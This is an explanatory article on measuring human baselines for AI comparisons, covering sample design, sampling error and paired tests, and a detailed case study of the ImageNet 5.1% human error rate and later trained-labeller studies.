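# How to establish a credible human baseline before calling an AI superhuman

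## What a human baseline measures

A human baseline is the measured performance of a defined group of people on a task that an AI system also performs. Researchers and developers compare the system's performance with this baseline, and often call the system superhuman if it does better. That description is incomplete unless they specify which people the system outperforms, on what task and under what conditions.

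Comparing people with AI is easy in games. When IBM's chess computer Deep Blue played Garry Kasparov, the world champion, the rules of chess determined who won. Most tasks have no such rules for deciding who did better. In classification, the sorting of images or texts into categories, people write the answers that count as correct. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) points out that the scoring therefore assumes people are right, although annotators make mistakes. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) criticizes researchers on language processing for often estimating the human score vaguely and then treating it as a settled level for systems to beat. But a baseline has seven parts, and changing any of them can change that score.

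### The parts of a baseline

SuperGLUE, a set of ten English language-understanding tasks from 2019, makes a good specimen, because Declerck and colleagues took its human scores apart.

The first part is the population, the group that the claim is about, such as adults, radiologists or fluent English speakers. The second is the sample of people who take the test, and the way they are recruited can make them represent a different population. For six of its tasks, SuperGLUE used workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. The workers did practice examples, and only those who scored at or above the median went on to the real test. So the population behind those six human scores is roughly the better half of the crowdworkers who turned up. This screening is defensible because careless workers lower a baseline, but the resulting scores don't describe a typical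 person.

People are usually tested on fewer items (individual questions or images) than the machine, because testing them is slow and expensive. AI systems answered the full SuperGLUE test sets, but the human scores on six of the tasks came from 100 items each, which was 3% of the test for one set of yes-or-no questions. Using a random subset doesn't bias the comparison, but it makes the human score noisier.

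Instructions include any training and worked examples. In Word in Context, the SuperGLUE task of judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the annotators were not lexicographers and had no list of the word's senses. The task was designed this way to mimic a model without such help, and giving the same annotators a dictionary would have made it a different test.

Time and equipment can matter as much as skill. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023) asked people to decide whether two photographs showed the same person. Forensic examiners, who compare faces for police and courts, did no better than students when they saw the photographs for 2 seconds, but did better when they had 30 seconds. According to *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?*, an earlier comparison of examiners,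 students and algorithms let the examiners work in their own laboratories with professional tools, while the students used a preset computer interface. The gap between the two groups therefore can't separate the effects of skill and equipment. Pay probably matters too. Hourly rates in SuperGLUE ranged from $3.60 to $23.75, and Declerck and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that low pay reduced some of the human scores.

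The sixth part is the reference labels, the answers that the benchmark counts as correct, whether or not they are true. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, gave 117 people a sample of items from nine benchmarks on topics such as irony, social situations and moral judgement. On average, the participants' answers matched the reference label 69.7% of the time. On a task about whether a remark is supportive, they matched it 45% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Ignorance would not push people below chance, so the participants probably understood "supportive" differently from how the benchmark defines it. A system that has learned the benchmark's labelling patterns could therefore outscore people on this task without understanding anything better than they do.

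The last step is to combine people's answers into one score. *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019) lists several ways to do this: averaging across judges, taking their majority vote, measuring how far annotators agree, or testing the researchers who built the dataset, as an "expert" ceiling. SuperGLUE uses more than one method for its human scores. Its 80.0% on Word in Context is an average of individuals, while its 93.6% on a task about whether one sentence follows from another is the majority vote of five people per item. Whatever the method, a score doesn't show which items people got wrong. Ying and colleagues therefore separate "human-level", meaning that a system matches or exceeds people's accuracy, from "human-like", meaning that it also shares their errors and doubts. Calling a system superhuman is a claim only about its accuracy compared with people's.

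### Superhuman compared with whom

"Better than humans" can mean better than a typical untrained person, a person with some training, the average expert, the best expert, or a group of experts working together. These claims are far apart, and the face-matching study has the numbers to show it. Towler and colleagues gave the same 20 difficult pairs of photographs to all of the following:

| Who took the test | How many | Average score |
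|---|---|---|
| Novices (police officers and students) | 106 | 76.2% |
| Face-recognition networks | 10 | 87.6% |
| Super-recognizers (untrained people with exceptional natural ability) | 37 | 88.0% |
| Forensic examiners working alone | 16 | 91.0% |
| Forensic laboratories (teams of two to seven) | 19 | 97.4% |

The score here is the area under the ROC curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen same-person pair gets a higher "same person" rating than a randomly chosen different-person pair, so random guessing scores 50%.

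A company selling one of these networks could truthfully announce that such systems outperform people, and a defence lawyer could truthfully reply that they fall well short of a forensic laboratory. The 87.6% figure supports the company's claim only for novices. The differences among networks, super-recognizers and lone examiners were small enough to be chance, so they don't show whether the networks are better or worse than the average expert.

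Comparing an AI with the best expert takes more care, because an average hides the people at the top. In *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms*, the newest of four networks scored above the median examiner, but nearly half of the examiners may have outscored it, and individual scores varied widely. Luck also explains part of the top score when 16 people take a 20-item test. A fair test would identify the top scorer on one set of items and measure that person on another. Networks have improved since these studies began, and *Super-recognizers sample visual information of superior computational value for facial recognition* now puts them at least level with the very best human performers. Finding out whether they also beat a laboratory team would require a separate measurement.

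People can be more accurate as a group even if they never meet. Averaging several examiners' separate ratings gave substantially more accurate results than examiners achieved alone, and majority voting has a similar effect. If five people are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 94% of the time. Real people tend to make mistakes on the same items, so the true gain is smaller. Still, a majority-vote baseline measures the performance of a small group, and a system can score below it while scoring above every member.

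Definitions of general-purpose AI also depend on which people a system is compared with. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades systems by their percentile among adults who have the skill in question, with "competent" at the 50th percentile and "expert" at the 90th. It would compare a system's English writing with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. The top grade, "superhuman", requires outperforming everyone. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets a higher bar for superintelligence, which must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem using 2010 technology. Nobody could run that comparison as a baseline, though it works as a definition.

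### Two kinds of sampling error

Even when the population is settled and the conditions are fair, the baseline score depends on luck, because a different sample of test items or of people would have given a different score.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, unseen pool, so the observed score is an estimate of the score on the whole pool. For right-or-wrong answers, the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the true score, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share correct and n is the number of questions. If a person labels 5,000 images and gets 90% right, the standard error is 0.42 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from 89.2% to 90.8%. If somebody repeated the exercise many times with fresh images and calculated the interval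 the same way each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain this person's true accuracy on the pool.

*This person's* accuracy. The imagined repetitions redraw the images and keep the person, so the narrow interval holds no information about how anybody else would do. When k people all answer the same n items, the error in estimating the population's average is approximately

√(P²/k + I²/n + R²/(kn))

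where P is the spread of ability among people, I the spread of difficulty among items, and R the leftover noise in single answers. With one person, k is 1 and the first term stays at P² however large n becomes. Some invented but plausible values make this concrete. Let P be 5 points, I 20 and R 22. One person who answers 5,000 items gives an error of about 5.0 points, and 50,000 items would leave it at 5.0. Spread the same 5,000 answers over 25 people, with 200 shared items each, and the error falls to about 1.8.

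Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, cite a claim of better-than-human image classification that rested on one annotator. They also found that the papers behind SuperGLUE's baselines often leave out how many people took part or how much they differed, so a reader cannot work out P or k.

A baseline can also have enough people but too few test items. Towler and colleagues tested 106 novices, enough to estimate the average novice's score on those 20 pairs quite well, but 20 pairs is a small sample of the pairs of faces that an examiner might meet. The statistics tutorial *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?* gives the general rule: if an analysis ignores variation among items or people, its conclusion may hold only for the items or people tested.

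When a person and a machine answer the same items, some of the item luck cancels because a hard batch lowers both scores, and a paired test makes use of this. Suppose a person scores 90% on 1,000 images and a machine scores 92%. If the scores are treated as unrelated, the 2-point gap is within the range of chance. But suppose both are right on 880 images and both are wrong on 60, so those 940 images don't show which is better. On the remaining 60, the machine alone is right 40 times and the person alone 20 times. If the two were equally good, those 60 should split like tosses of a fair coin, which would be at least this lopsided only slightly more than 1% of the time. So the machine is probably better than this person on images of this sort. Miller describes the added precision as free, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparison generally. Both discuss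 comparisons between models, but the arithmetic is the same when one of the two is human. Pairing does not remove the uncertainty that comes from testing only one person.

### Forced choice and the few-observer design

Psychophysics is the experimental study of how measured properties of a stimulus relate to what an observer perceives or can report. Psychophysicists have carefully measured human perception since the nineteenth century, and several of the better comparisons of human and machine vision use their methods.

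In a forced-choice task, the observer must pick one of a fixed set of answers. An open question about what a picture shows might get "spaniel" from one person, "dog" from another, and "no idea" from a third who half saw it. Somebody must then decide which answers count, and people who guess when unsure can outscore people who don't. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) used 16 categories, such as chair, dog and airplane, with equal numbers of images in each, so blind guessing would score 1 in 16, or 6.25%. A score means little without this guessing rate. A crude but useful assumption is that observers either know the answer or guess blindly. The share they know is then (score − guessing rate) ÷ (1 − guessing rate), so a score of 55% means that they knew about 52% of the answers if there were 16 options, and 10% if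 there were two.

Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, report a version of the task in which observers had to tell which of two presentations contained a closed outline. Observers were right 88.39% of the time, with a standard error of 2.96 points. That gives a 95% interval of roughly 82.6% to 94.2%, far above the 50% expected from guessing.

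The other borrowed method comes from psychophysics, where researchers often test only a handful of observers, sometimes two or three, on a very large number of trials. Smith and Little (2018) defend this practice in *Small is beautiful*. Each observer is a complete experiment, so three observers with the same pattern of results amount to an experiment and two replications. Practice reduces variability both between observers and between trials. It also brings observers close to the limit of what their visual system can do, which is usually what the researcher wants to know. Hermann Ebbinghaus worked out his law of forgetting by testing only himself, and it has held up for more than a century.

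Geirhos and colleagues chose this approach over crowdsourcing, which collects fewer answers each from many people on their own computers. After an eyesight test, their 90 observers completed 85,120 trials, about 950 each on average, in a darkened room at a fixed distance from a calibrated screen. A crowdworker may have a dim laptop and be distracted by a child. But crowdsourcing reaches a larger and more varied group of people. Cowley and colleagues note that researchers have reproduced classic psychology experiments with it, provided that they screen out inattentive workers, for instance by including easy questions with known answers.

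Whether a few observers are enough depends on how much people differ at the task. Practised observers differ little at detecting faint contrast, so three may represent many. People differ a great deal at matching faces or naming breeds of dog, so the P in the formula above again matters fully. Smith and Little accept that questions about how an ability varies across a population need larger samples. A smaller disagreement is about who may take part. Observers in vision experiments are often members of the laboratory, but Cowley and colleagues advise against testing members of the research team.

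### Top-1, top-5 and multi-label accuracy

Many image-recognition claims are based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs whose standard test has 1,000 categories. Researchers score it in three ways, and the same answers can pass or fail depending on the method. For example, a photograph might show a desk with a monitor, a keyboard and a coffee mug, and have the reference label "desk".

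Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the first guess matches the reference label. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which any of five guesses matches it. Multi-label accuracy is the share for which a single guess matches any of the labels that reviewers have already judged valid for the image, such as "desk", "monitor", "keyboard" and "mug".

| Guesses, in order | Top-1 | Top-5 | Multi-label |
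|---|---|---|---|
| desk, monitor, keyboard, mug, mouse | right | right | right |
| monitor, keyboard, desk, mouse, mug | wrong | right | right |
| printer, desk, monitor, lamp, keyboard | wrong | right | wrong |

The second answerer saw the picture correctly but loses the top-1 point for naming a different object from the one the labeller had in mind. The third saw a printer that is not there, but this does not count as an error under top-5 accuracy. The 5.1% error rate that people quote as human performance on ImageNet is a top-5 figure.

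## The 5.1% human error rate on ImageNet

One man produced that figure, in about a week, in the late summer of 2014. Andrej Karpathy worked in the Stanford laboratory that ran the yearly ImageNet contest. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, call him annotator A1 and give his score in a few pages near the end of a long paper about the contest. Karpathy (2014), in *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet*, told more of the story on his blog. (A ConvNet is a convolutional neural network, the kind of system that by then dominated image recognition.)

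Teams in the contest submitted five guesses for each of 100,000 test photographs, and the organizers kept the reference labels secret. The winning top-5 error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 6.7% in 2014, when Google's GoogLeNet won. Karpathy wanted to know how well a person would do.

The human error rate is above 0%, even though people supplied the labels, partly because the labellers had an easier job. To fill the category "Border terrier", the organizers searched the web for those words and then asked workers whether each photograph showed a Border terrier. Someone taking the test sees the photograph without that suggestion and has to find "Border terrier" among 1,000 categories, more than 120 of which are dogs. Some photographs also contain several of the listed objects, although only one counts, and some reference labels are wrong.

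### Finding somebody to take the test

Karpathy built a web page that showed the test image on one side and all 1,000 categories on the other. Related categories, such as motor vehicles, were grouped together, and each category had 13 example photographs from the training set. The annotator scrolled through the list or searched it by text, then clicked on five categories.

Karpathy struggled to find people who could label the images well. He considered hiring Mechanical Turk workers, and then undergraduates. He held a labelling party for the experts in his laboratory, but even colleagues who had worked with the categories for a while found the task extremely hard. He then made the task easier by using GoogLeNet's predictions to cut the list from 1,000 categories to about 100, but people still overlooked categories, and their error rates ran as high as 13% to 15%. In the end he decided that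 the most efficient way to get anywhere near GoogLeNet's accuracy was to train himself and do the labelling on his own.

The baseline came from an insider who kept going after others had stopped and who knew the score he was trying to match. Cowley and colleagues later advised against testing members of the research team, which would have ruled him out. His motivation probably made the baseline harder to beat than a hired annotator's would have been. That makes it a better test of claims about what a determined person can do, but it is a poor guide to how people in general perform.

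He practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 randomly chosen test images at about one a minute, or about 25 hours in total. He recognized some images immediately but spent several minutes on others, especially breeds of dog and species of bird or monkey. He said he enjoyed only the first 200 or so. He also persuaded another expert, annotator A2, to spend a few hours on the task.

| | A1 | A2 |
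|---|---|---|
| Practice images | 500 | 100 |
| Test images labelled | 1,500 | 258 |
| Annotator's top-5 error | 5.1% | 12.0% |
| GoogLeNet's top-5 error on the same images | 6.8% | 5.8% |
| Images only the annotator got right | 72 | 8 |
| Images only GoogLeNet got right | 46 | 24 |
| Images both got wrong | 30 | 7 |

### One table, two verdicts

Russakovsky and colleagues tested A1's lead over GoogLeNet as if the two had labelled separate sets of images. They got a one-sided p-value of 0.022, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, chance would put the person at least this far ahead 2.2% of the time. Counting equally large leads for GoogLeNet as well doubles the p-value to 0.044.

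But A1 and GoogLeNet labelled the same 1,500 images, so a paired test makes better use of the data. Only one of the two was right on 118 images, A1 on 72 and GoogLeNet on 46. If they were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about 2% of the time. The 95% interval for A1's lead runs from about 0.3 to 3.2 percentage points. A1 was probably better than GoogLeNet on images of this kind, though perhaps not by much.

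The same test on the second column favors GoogLeNet over A2. Of the 32 images that only one of them classified correctly, GoogLeNet got 24 right, and a fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven only 0.7% of the time. The evidence that GoogLeNet beat A2 is therefore stronger than the evidence that A1 beat GoogLeNet, even though A2 labelled about a sixth as many images as A1. If A2 had been the only annotator, someone could have claimed superhuman image classification in September 2014 and supported it with a statistically significant result.

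Russakovsky and colleagues concluded that a trained human annotator is capable of outperforming the best model, and that reaching this level takes a significant amount of training. One person who outperforms the model is enough to establish the first claim. A2's result is consistent with the second but can't establish it, because A2 differed from A1 in more than the number of practice images.

### What the annotators got wrong

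The researchers went through A1's 76 errors and GoogLeNet's 102 by hand and sorted most of them by cause.

| Cause of error | A1 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained categories (breeds and species) | 28 | 7 |
| Class unawareness | 18 | does not apply |
| Several listed objects in one image | 12 | 24 |
| Too few example photographs of the category | 4 | does not apply |
| Small or thin object | 0 | 22 |
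| Photo filter | 0 | 13 |
| Abstract depiction (sketch, statue, toy) | 0 | 6 |

Fine-grained categories account for 37% of A1's errors. He could see that a picture showed a dog, but his five guesses did not always include the right breed. A dog-show judge wouldn't have this gap in knowledge, at least for dogs, and the researchers expected specialists to make far fewer of these errors. The effect on the score also depends on which categories the organizers included. With a dozen dog categories instead of more than 120, A1 would have done better relative to GoogLeNet. Excluding fine-grained errors on both sides, GoogLeNet made 95 errors and A1 made 48.

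Class unawareness, which accounted for 24% of his errors, means that the annotator didn't know the right category was on the list. Once somebody points the category out, it is usually obvious that it fits, so it is hard to call this a failure of vision. A network trained on 1.2 million images has an output for every category. But a person who has practised on 500 images, each with a single reference label, has seen at most half of the 1,000 categories as an answer, and a person who has practised on 100 has seen at most a tenth. The 16-category tests that Geirhos and colleagues ran avoid the problem, because anybody can keep 16 options in mind.

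Nearly half of A2's errors (48.8%) occurred because the annotator didn't realize the correct category was on the list. If both annotators had known the whole list and labeled all such images correctly, A1's error rate would have fallen from 5.1% to 3.9%, and A2's from 12.0% to about 6.2%, close to GoogLeNet's 5.8% on the same images. About two thirds of the gap between the annotators would have disappeared. This assumption is generous, since an annotator who remembers a category can still choose wrongly, but much of the gap seems to come from familiarity with the list.

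GoogLeNet made different kinds of errors from A1. It missed an ant on a stem and a pair of sunglasses on a standing person, and it did badly with photographs that people had run through colour filters. None of A1's errors happened because an object was small or thin. The researchers suggest that people can use the rest of the scene, so that a few barely visible feathers near somebody's hand are enough to identify a quill. A1's 5.1% error rate and GoogLeNet's 6.8% came from quite different weaknesses, so the small gap between them doesn't measure a difference in a single ability.

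If specialists removed every fine-grained error and practice removed every class-unawareness error, 30 of A1's 76 errors would remain, an error rate of 2.0%. In a February 2015 update to his post, Karpathy estimated from his own error types that a group of very dedicated experts might reach 3%, and that about 2% was an optimistic limit.

The 204 images that both annotators labeled provide a little direct evidence about groups. Both annotators were right on 174 of them, only A1 on 19, only A2 on 6, and neither on 5. Russakovsky and colleagues imagined an "optimistic" annotator who is right whenever at least one of the two is. This annotator would miss only 5 images, an error rate of 2.4%, compared with 4.9% for GoogLeNet.

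A real pair of people could not count on an error rate of 2.4%, because the imaginary annotator gets up to ten guesses, five from each person, while GoogLeNet gets five. Under the contest's rules, the pair would have to cut their combined list to five without knowing which of them was right, and would lose some of the 25 images that only one of them labelled correctly. The researchers also took the results as a hint that human errors are not strongly correlated. That is true, but the two annotators failed together on 5 images, and independent errors would have produced only about 1.3 such failures. The researchers judged that two of those five images had wrong reference labels, so more skill would not have helped with them. A second person would probably have improved on A1's score, but by less than the 2.4% suggests.

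### People without the training

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress, later tested people who had not trained for the task. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that five people, including some of the researchers' friends, used Karpathy's interface and had top-5 accuracies between 74% and 89%, with a median of 81%. The median error rate was therefore 19%, nearly four times A1's 5.1%.

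The trial was informal. The five were not a random sample, they worked under different conditions, and they had no time limit, so each continued until their patience ran out. Friends of AI researchers are probably more patient with such a task than most people, which suggests that a typical adult would do worse. The figure is still useful because ordinary readers who hear that a computer beats "humans" at recognizing pictures may well imagine people like these five.

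The year in which machines overtook people depends on the baseline. Against the AI Impacts median, it was 2012, when AlexNet won the contest with an error rate of 15.3%. Against A2's 12.0%, it was 2013, when the best entry reached 11.2%. Against A1, it was 2015. AI Impacts describes the three years from 2012 to 2015 as the time machines took to go from the untrained human level to the trained one. It adds that nobody knows how well a highly talented and trained person would do, since classifying ImageNet pictures is not a popular activity.

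### The claim of February 2015

He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), a team at Microsoft Research in Beijing, reported a top-5 error of 4.94% on the full set of 100,000 test images, below the 5.1% human error rate. Their paper, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, is mainly about a way of building and training deep networks, but its subtitle is "Surpassing Human-Level Performance on ImageNet Classification". To the team's knowledge, this was the first published result to beat human performance on this challenge.

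The team got the 4.94% by combining the outputs of six networks, so six networks together narrowly beat one person. Their best single network had an error rate of 5.71%, worse than A1's, though on a separate public set, the validation images. A like-for-like comparison would be one network against one person, which the network loses on these figures, or six networks against a group of people, which nobody had measured.

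Kaiming He and colleagues explained that the human baseline came from one well-trained annotator, who labelled a random 1,500 images using a special interface with example photographs. They also warned that a better result on this dataset does not mean that machine vision is better than human vision at recognizing objects in general. On everyday categories, they wrote, machines still made obvious errors in cases that are trivial for people. Their own system, for example, failed on 49% of the letter openers, 38% of the spotlights and 36% of the restaurants, although it made no top-5 errors in 113 of the 1,000 categories.

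Eckel wrote in *Microsoft Researchers’ Algorithm Sets ImageNet Challenge Milestone*, a post on Microsoft's research blog, that the system had for the first time eclipsed "the abilities of people" to classify the objects in the challenge, although the human baseline came from one annotator. Eckel also quoted the team's warning, which Jian Sun, one of the researchers, explained using sheep. He said that people have no trouble telling a sheep from a cow and computers sometimes do, but computers are better at telling breeds of sheep apart. The hand-sorted errors of A1 and GoogLeNet show the same pattern.

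### A lead of two images

Annotator A1 made 76 errors on 1,500 images, a rate of 5.07%. The standard error is 0.57 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 4.0% to 6.2%. The Microsoft system's error rate of 4.94%, which was claimed to be superhuman, is well inside that interval, and so is the single network's 5.71%. On this evidence, A1's true error rate could be higher or lower than the Microsoft system's.

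An error rate of 4.94% on A1's sample would be 74 errors, only two fewer than he made. Russakovsky and colleagues had judged about five reference labels in that sample to be wrong, so the lead was smaller than the known label noise. Their estimate of 0.3% wrong labels was probably far too low. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) found that about 12% of the labels in the validation set were wrong.

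Luck in the choice of images could also account for Microsoft's whole lead. GoogLeNet had an error rate of 6.80% on A1's 1,500 images and 6.66% on the full test set, so A1's images may have been slightly harder than average. Subtracting that difference from his score roughly corrects for this and gives 4.93%, just below Microsoft's 4.94%. The correction is well within the noise, so it doesn't show that A1 did better.

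The Microsoft team needed a paired test, which would have compared their system with A1 on the same 1,500 images he labeled. They compared overall error rates instead. Without pairing, A1 would have had to label about 115,000 images before an interval around his error rate could separate 5.07% from 4.94%. That is more than the whole test set, and at a minute per image it would take about 1,900 hours, or nearly a year of full-time work.

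All of this concerns A1 alone. One person's results can't be used to estimate P, the spread of ability among people, so they give no interval for people in general. Adding A2 hardly helps. The two error rates average 8.5%, and the standard 95% interval for a mean based on two people extends about 44 percentage points either side of that, from below zero to above 50%. Even this interval assumes that the two were drawn at random from one population, although one had practised five times as much as the other.

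Karpathy had reached much the same view by mid-February 2015, when several systems had passed his score. He wrote in his update that human accuracy lies on a curve rather than at a single point, because people make fewer errors with more effort and expertise. His own error rate was 5.1%, while his labmates, who had almost no training and less patience, had error rates of up to 15%.

Only one person achieved the 5.1% error rate, but some descriptions of the human baseline obscure this. The public version of the labelling page attributes the figure to "our best annotators". Karpathy writes on his website that people sometimes jokingly call him the reference human for ImageNet. The AI Index, a yearly report on the state of AI, plotted a human line on its ImageNet chart, and a footnote in its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* explains that the line represents a single person annotating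 images and is not representative. The 2025 edition included a chart, described in The Decoder's *AI Index 2025 documents continued growth in AI capabilities and adoption*, that sets human performance to 100% for every task, including image classification. On that scale, readers can't tell whether a baseline came from one person or a thousand. A firmer ImageNet baseline needed more people, and Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) trained five for *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*.

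## Five trained people against ImageNet models

Annotator A1 produced the 5.1% figure in about a week. Shankar and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley and Google spent more than a year on their baseline. Five members of the team, labeled A to E, learned ImageNet's 1,000 categories and then classified 2,000 photographs. The team also tested 72 models on the same photographs. Half came from ImageNet and half from ImageNetV2, a newer test set whose makers had tried to copy ImageNet's as closely as they could.

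The team first decided which answers were right, then trained the five labellers, tested them, and reviewed their answers.

### Deciding which answers are right

The team scored both the people and the models by multi-label accuracy, which accepts any valid label. Top-5 accuracy was too generous for their purpose. ImageNet has five categories of turtle, for example, so anyone who recognizes a turtle can list all five and be sure of a correct answer. Across the 72 models, top-5 accuracy was typically 7.4 points higher than multi-label accuracy, and top-1 accuracy was typically 8.9 points lower.

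The team could not check all 1,000 possible labels for every image, so they checked only the labels that at least one model had predicted. Starting in November 2018, A, B and C collected the top prediction of each of the 72 models on 20,000 ImageNet images and 20,683 ImageNetV2 images. This gave them 182,597 different predictions, about 4.5 per image, and they spent three months marking each one right or wrong.

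An image could have several correct labels because it showed several listed objects, because categories overlapped, or because the photograph was unclear. For example, ImageNet defines "tusker" as any animal with visible tusks, so an African elephant with visible tusks fits both categories. In an unclear photograph, a shore might belong to a lake or to the sea. Of the ImageNet images, 18.2% had more than one correct label, and those images had 2.3 correct labels on average.

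A weakness of this method is that the answer key doesn't cover valid answers that a person gives but no model ever gave. The team dealt with this in the fourth phase.

### Training, testing and review

In October 2019, after a long break, all five labellers began training on 3,000 ImageNet images outside the annotated set. They designed the training around the three weaknesses that Russakovsky and colleagues had found in A1 and A2.

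To learn breeds and species, the five people practiced on one group of animals at a time, such as terriers, monkeys, or marmots and beavers, and found out immediately whether each answer was right. They wrote down what they learned in a 400-page guide, with detailed entries for 431 categories, and asked a dog-competition judge with 20 years' experience about the dogs that were hardest to identify. They could search the list of categories or browse it as a tree, to avoid forgetting that one existed. During the test they also had 100 example photographs per category, compared with 13 for A1.

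The test ran from December 2019 to January 2020. The team drew 1,000 images from each test set, balanced across the categories, and shuffled them together. The labellers could consult only the guide and the example photographs. They spent a median of 26 seconds on an image, but the median labeller needed 36 hours in total, or about 65 seconds per image. A few hard images account for the difference, and one took 40 minutes.

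The labellers then reviewed the answers. They could not see which answers were their own, and the team mixed in random model predictions so that every image had both human and machine answers to judge. The review changed the answer key for 680 of the 2,000 images, about a third, although three people had already spent three months on it. Some changes added valid answers that only people had given. Others corrected earlier decisions, because the reviewers now knew the categories much better.

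### The scores

The table ranks the five people and three of the models by multi-label accuracy on ImageNet, with 95% confidence intervals in the last two columns. ResNet-50 is a widely used older network. AdvProp and FixRes were among the strongest models at the time, and FixRes was trained on about a billion Instagram photographs as well as ImageNet.

| | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Points lost | ImageNet interval | ImageNetV2 interval |
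|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human E | 97.3% | 96.5% | 0.7 | 96.0–98.2 | 95.6–97.9 |
| Human C | 96.2% | 96.7% | −0.5 | 94.9–97.3 | 95.9–98.1 |
| Human D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 0.9 | 94.3–96.9 | 93.7–96.4 |
| FixRes | 95.5% | 89.6% | 5.9 | 94.0–96.7 | 87.9–91.8 |
| Human B | 94.7% | 93.9% | 0.8 | 93.1–96.0 | 92.6–95.6 |
| AdvProp | 93.6% | 88.3% | 5.3 | 91.9–95.0 | 86.5–90.6 |
| Human A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 0.8 | 90.0–93.5 | 89.6–93.2 |
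| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 8.4 | 81.8–86.4 | 73.2–78.7 |

On ImageNet, the best model, FixRes, scored above participants A and B and below C, D and E. Its confidence interval overlaps with E's, but a paired test of the two by Shankar and colleagues gave a p-value of 0.037. On 1,000 images, E made about 27 errors and FixRes about 45. The p-value is consistent with roughly 42 images that only E got right and 24 that only FixRes got right. Both would then have been wrong on only about three images, so most of their errors would have been on different images.

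The evidence for E's lead is weaker than the p-value suggests, because E was the best of five people on these same images. Multiplying the p-value by five, a standard but severe correction for comparing five people, gives about 0.19. FixRes was also the best or luckiest of many models, which tends to make E's lead look smaller. Choosing the best person by ImageNetV2 scores instead gives C, who beat FixRes on ImageNet by only 0.7 points, or seven images, which could easily be chance. The phrase "on par" in the paper's abstract seems about right for the best labeller and the best models of 2020 on the original test set.

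The result is much clearer for older systems. All five people were 3 to 9 points more accurate than models at the level of early 2015, when the first superhuman claims appeared. If this baseline had existed then, even the least accurate person's score would have contradicted those claims.

### Dogs, other animals and objects

ImageNet has 118 categories of dog, 292 of other animals and 590 of inanimate objects. The published results give accuracy on all images, on images without dogs, and on objects alone. The ImageNet sample was balanced, with about one image per category, so subtraction gives approximate scores for dogs and for other animals.

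| On ImageNet | Dogs | Other animals | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the five people | about 80% | about 94% | 98.4% |
| Human C | about 80% | about 97% | 99.1% |
| Human E | about 86% | about 98% | 98.8% |
| FixRes | about 92% | about 98% | 95.0% |

Each dog score is based on only about 118 images and could be off by several points, but the overall pattern is clear enough. The model was better at dogs, the best people matched it on other animals, and people were better at objects. Even A, who had the lowest overall score, got 97.0% of the objects right.

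C was the only person to score above 99% on objects, with 99.1% on ImageNet and 99.8% on ImageNetV2. FixRes scored 95.0% and 89.1%, which is 4.1 and 10.7 points lower.

All five people missed the same 10 images, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 models missed the same 27 images, 19 of them from object categories such as cup, nail and spotlight. Only two images, both of dogs, were missed by every person and every model.

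As with A1 and GoogLeNet, the overall ranking depends on how many dogs the test includes. If dogs made up about a third of the categories instead of about 12%, E and FixRes would tie on these figures, though neither's ability would have changed. Shankar and colleagues recommend reporting dogs, other animals and objects separately, which would let readers see this effect.

### A second test set

Researchers had measured progress on the same ImageNet test images for almost a decade and might have tuned their models too closely to them. To check, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built ImageNetV2, a set of 10,000 new images gathered by repeating the original collection process (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019).

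They took photographs from Flickr, one of the original sources, using similar search terms and a similar period. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw grids of 48 photographs and selected those that belonged to a named category. At least ten workers judged each photograph, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. A low frequency usually means the photograph is confusing or its proposed label is wrong. For the main version of the new test set, the researchers chose photographs so that each category had about the same mix of selection frequencies as ImageNet.

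Every model did worse on the new photographs. The best one's top-1 accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and most models lost between 11 and 14 points.

If excessive tuning were the cause, later models should have gained less on the new images, because their developers had had longer to tune them to the old ones. Instead, each extra point on ImageNet went with about 1.1 extra points on ImageNetV2, and the models stayed in almost the same order. Recht and colleagues concluded that tuning was an unlikely cause, although they couldn't rule out that it had lowered every model's accuracy on the new images by a similar amount.

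The researchers thought it more likely that the new photographs were slightly harder. Two other versions of the test set support this. On the version made from the photographs with the highest selection frequencies, models scored an average of 2.1 points higher than on ImageNet, whereas on the main version they scored 11.8 points lower. All of these photographs came from the same pool, and the researchers had removed the wrongly labelled ones by hand.

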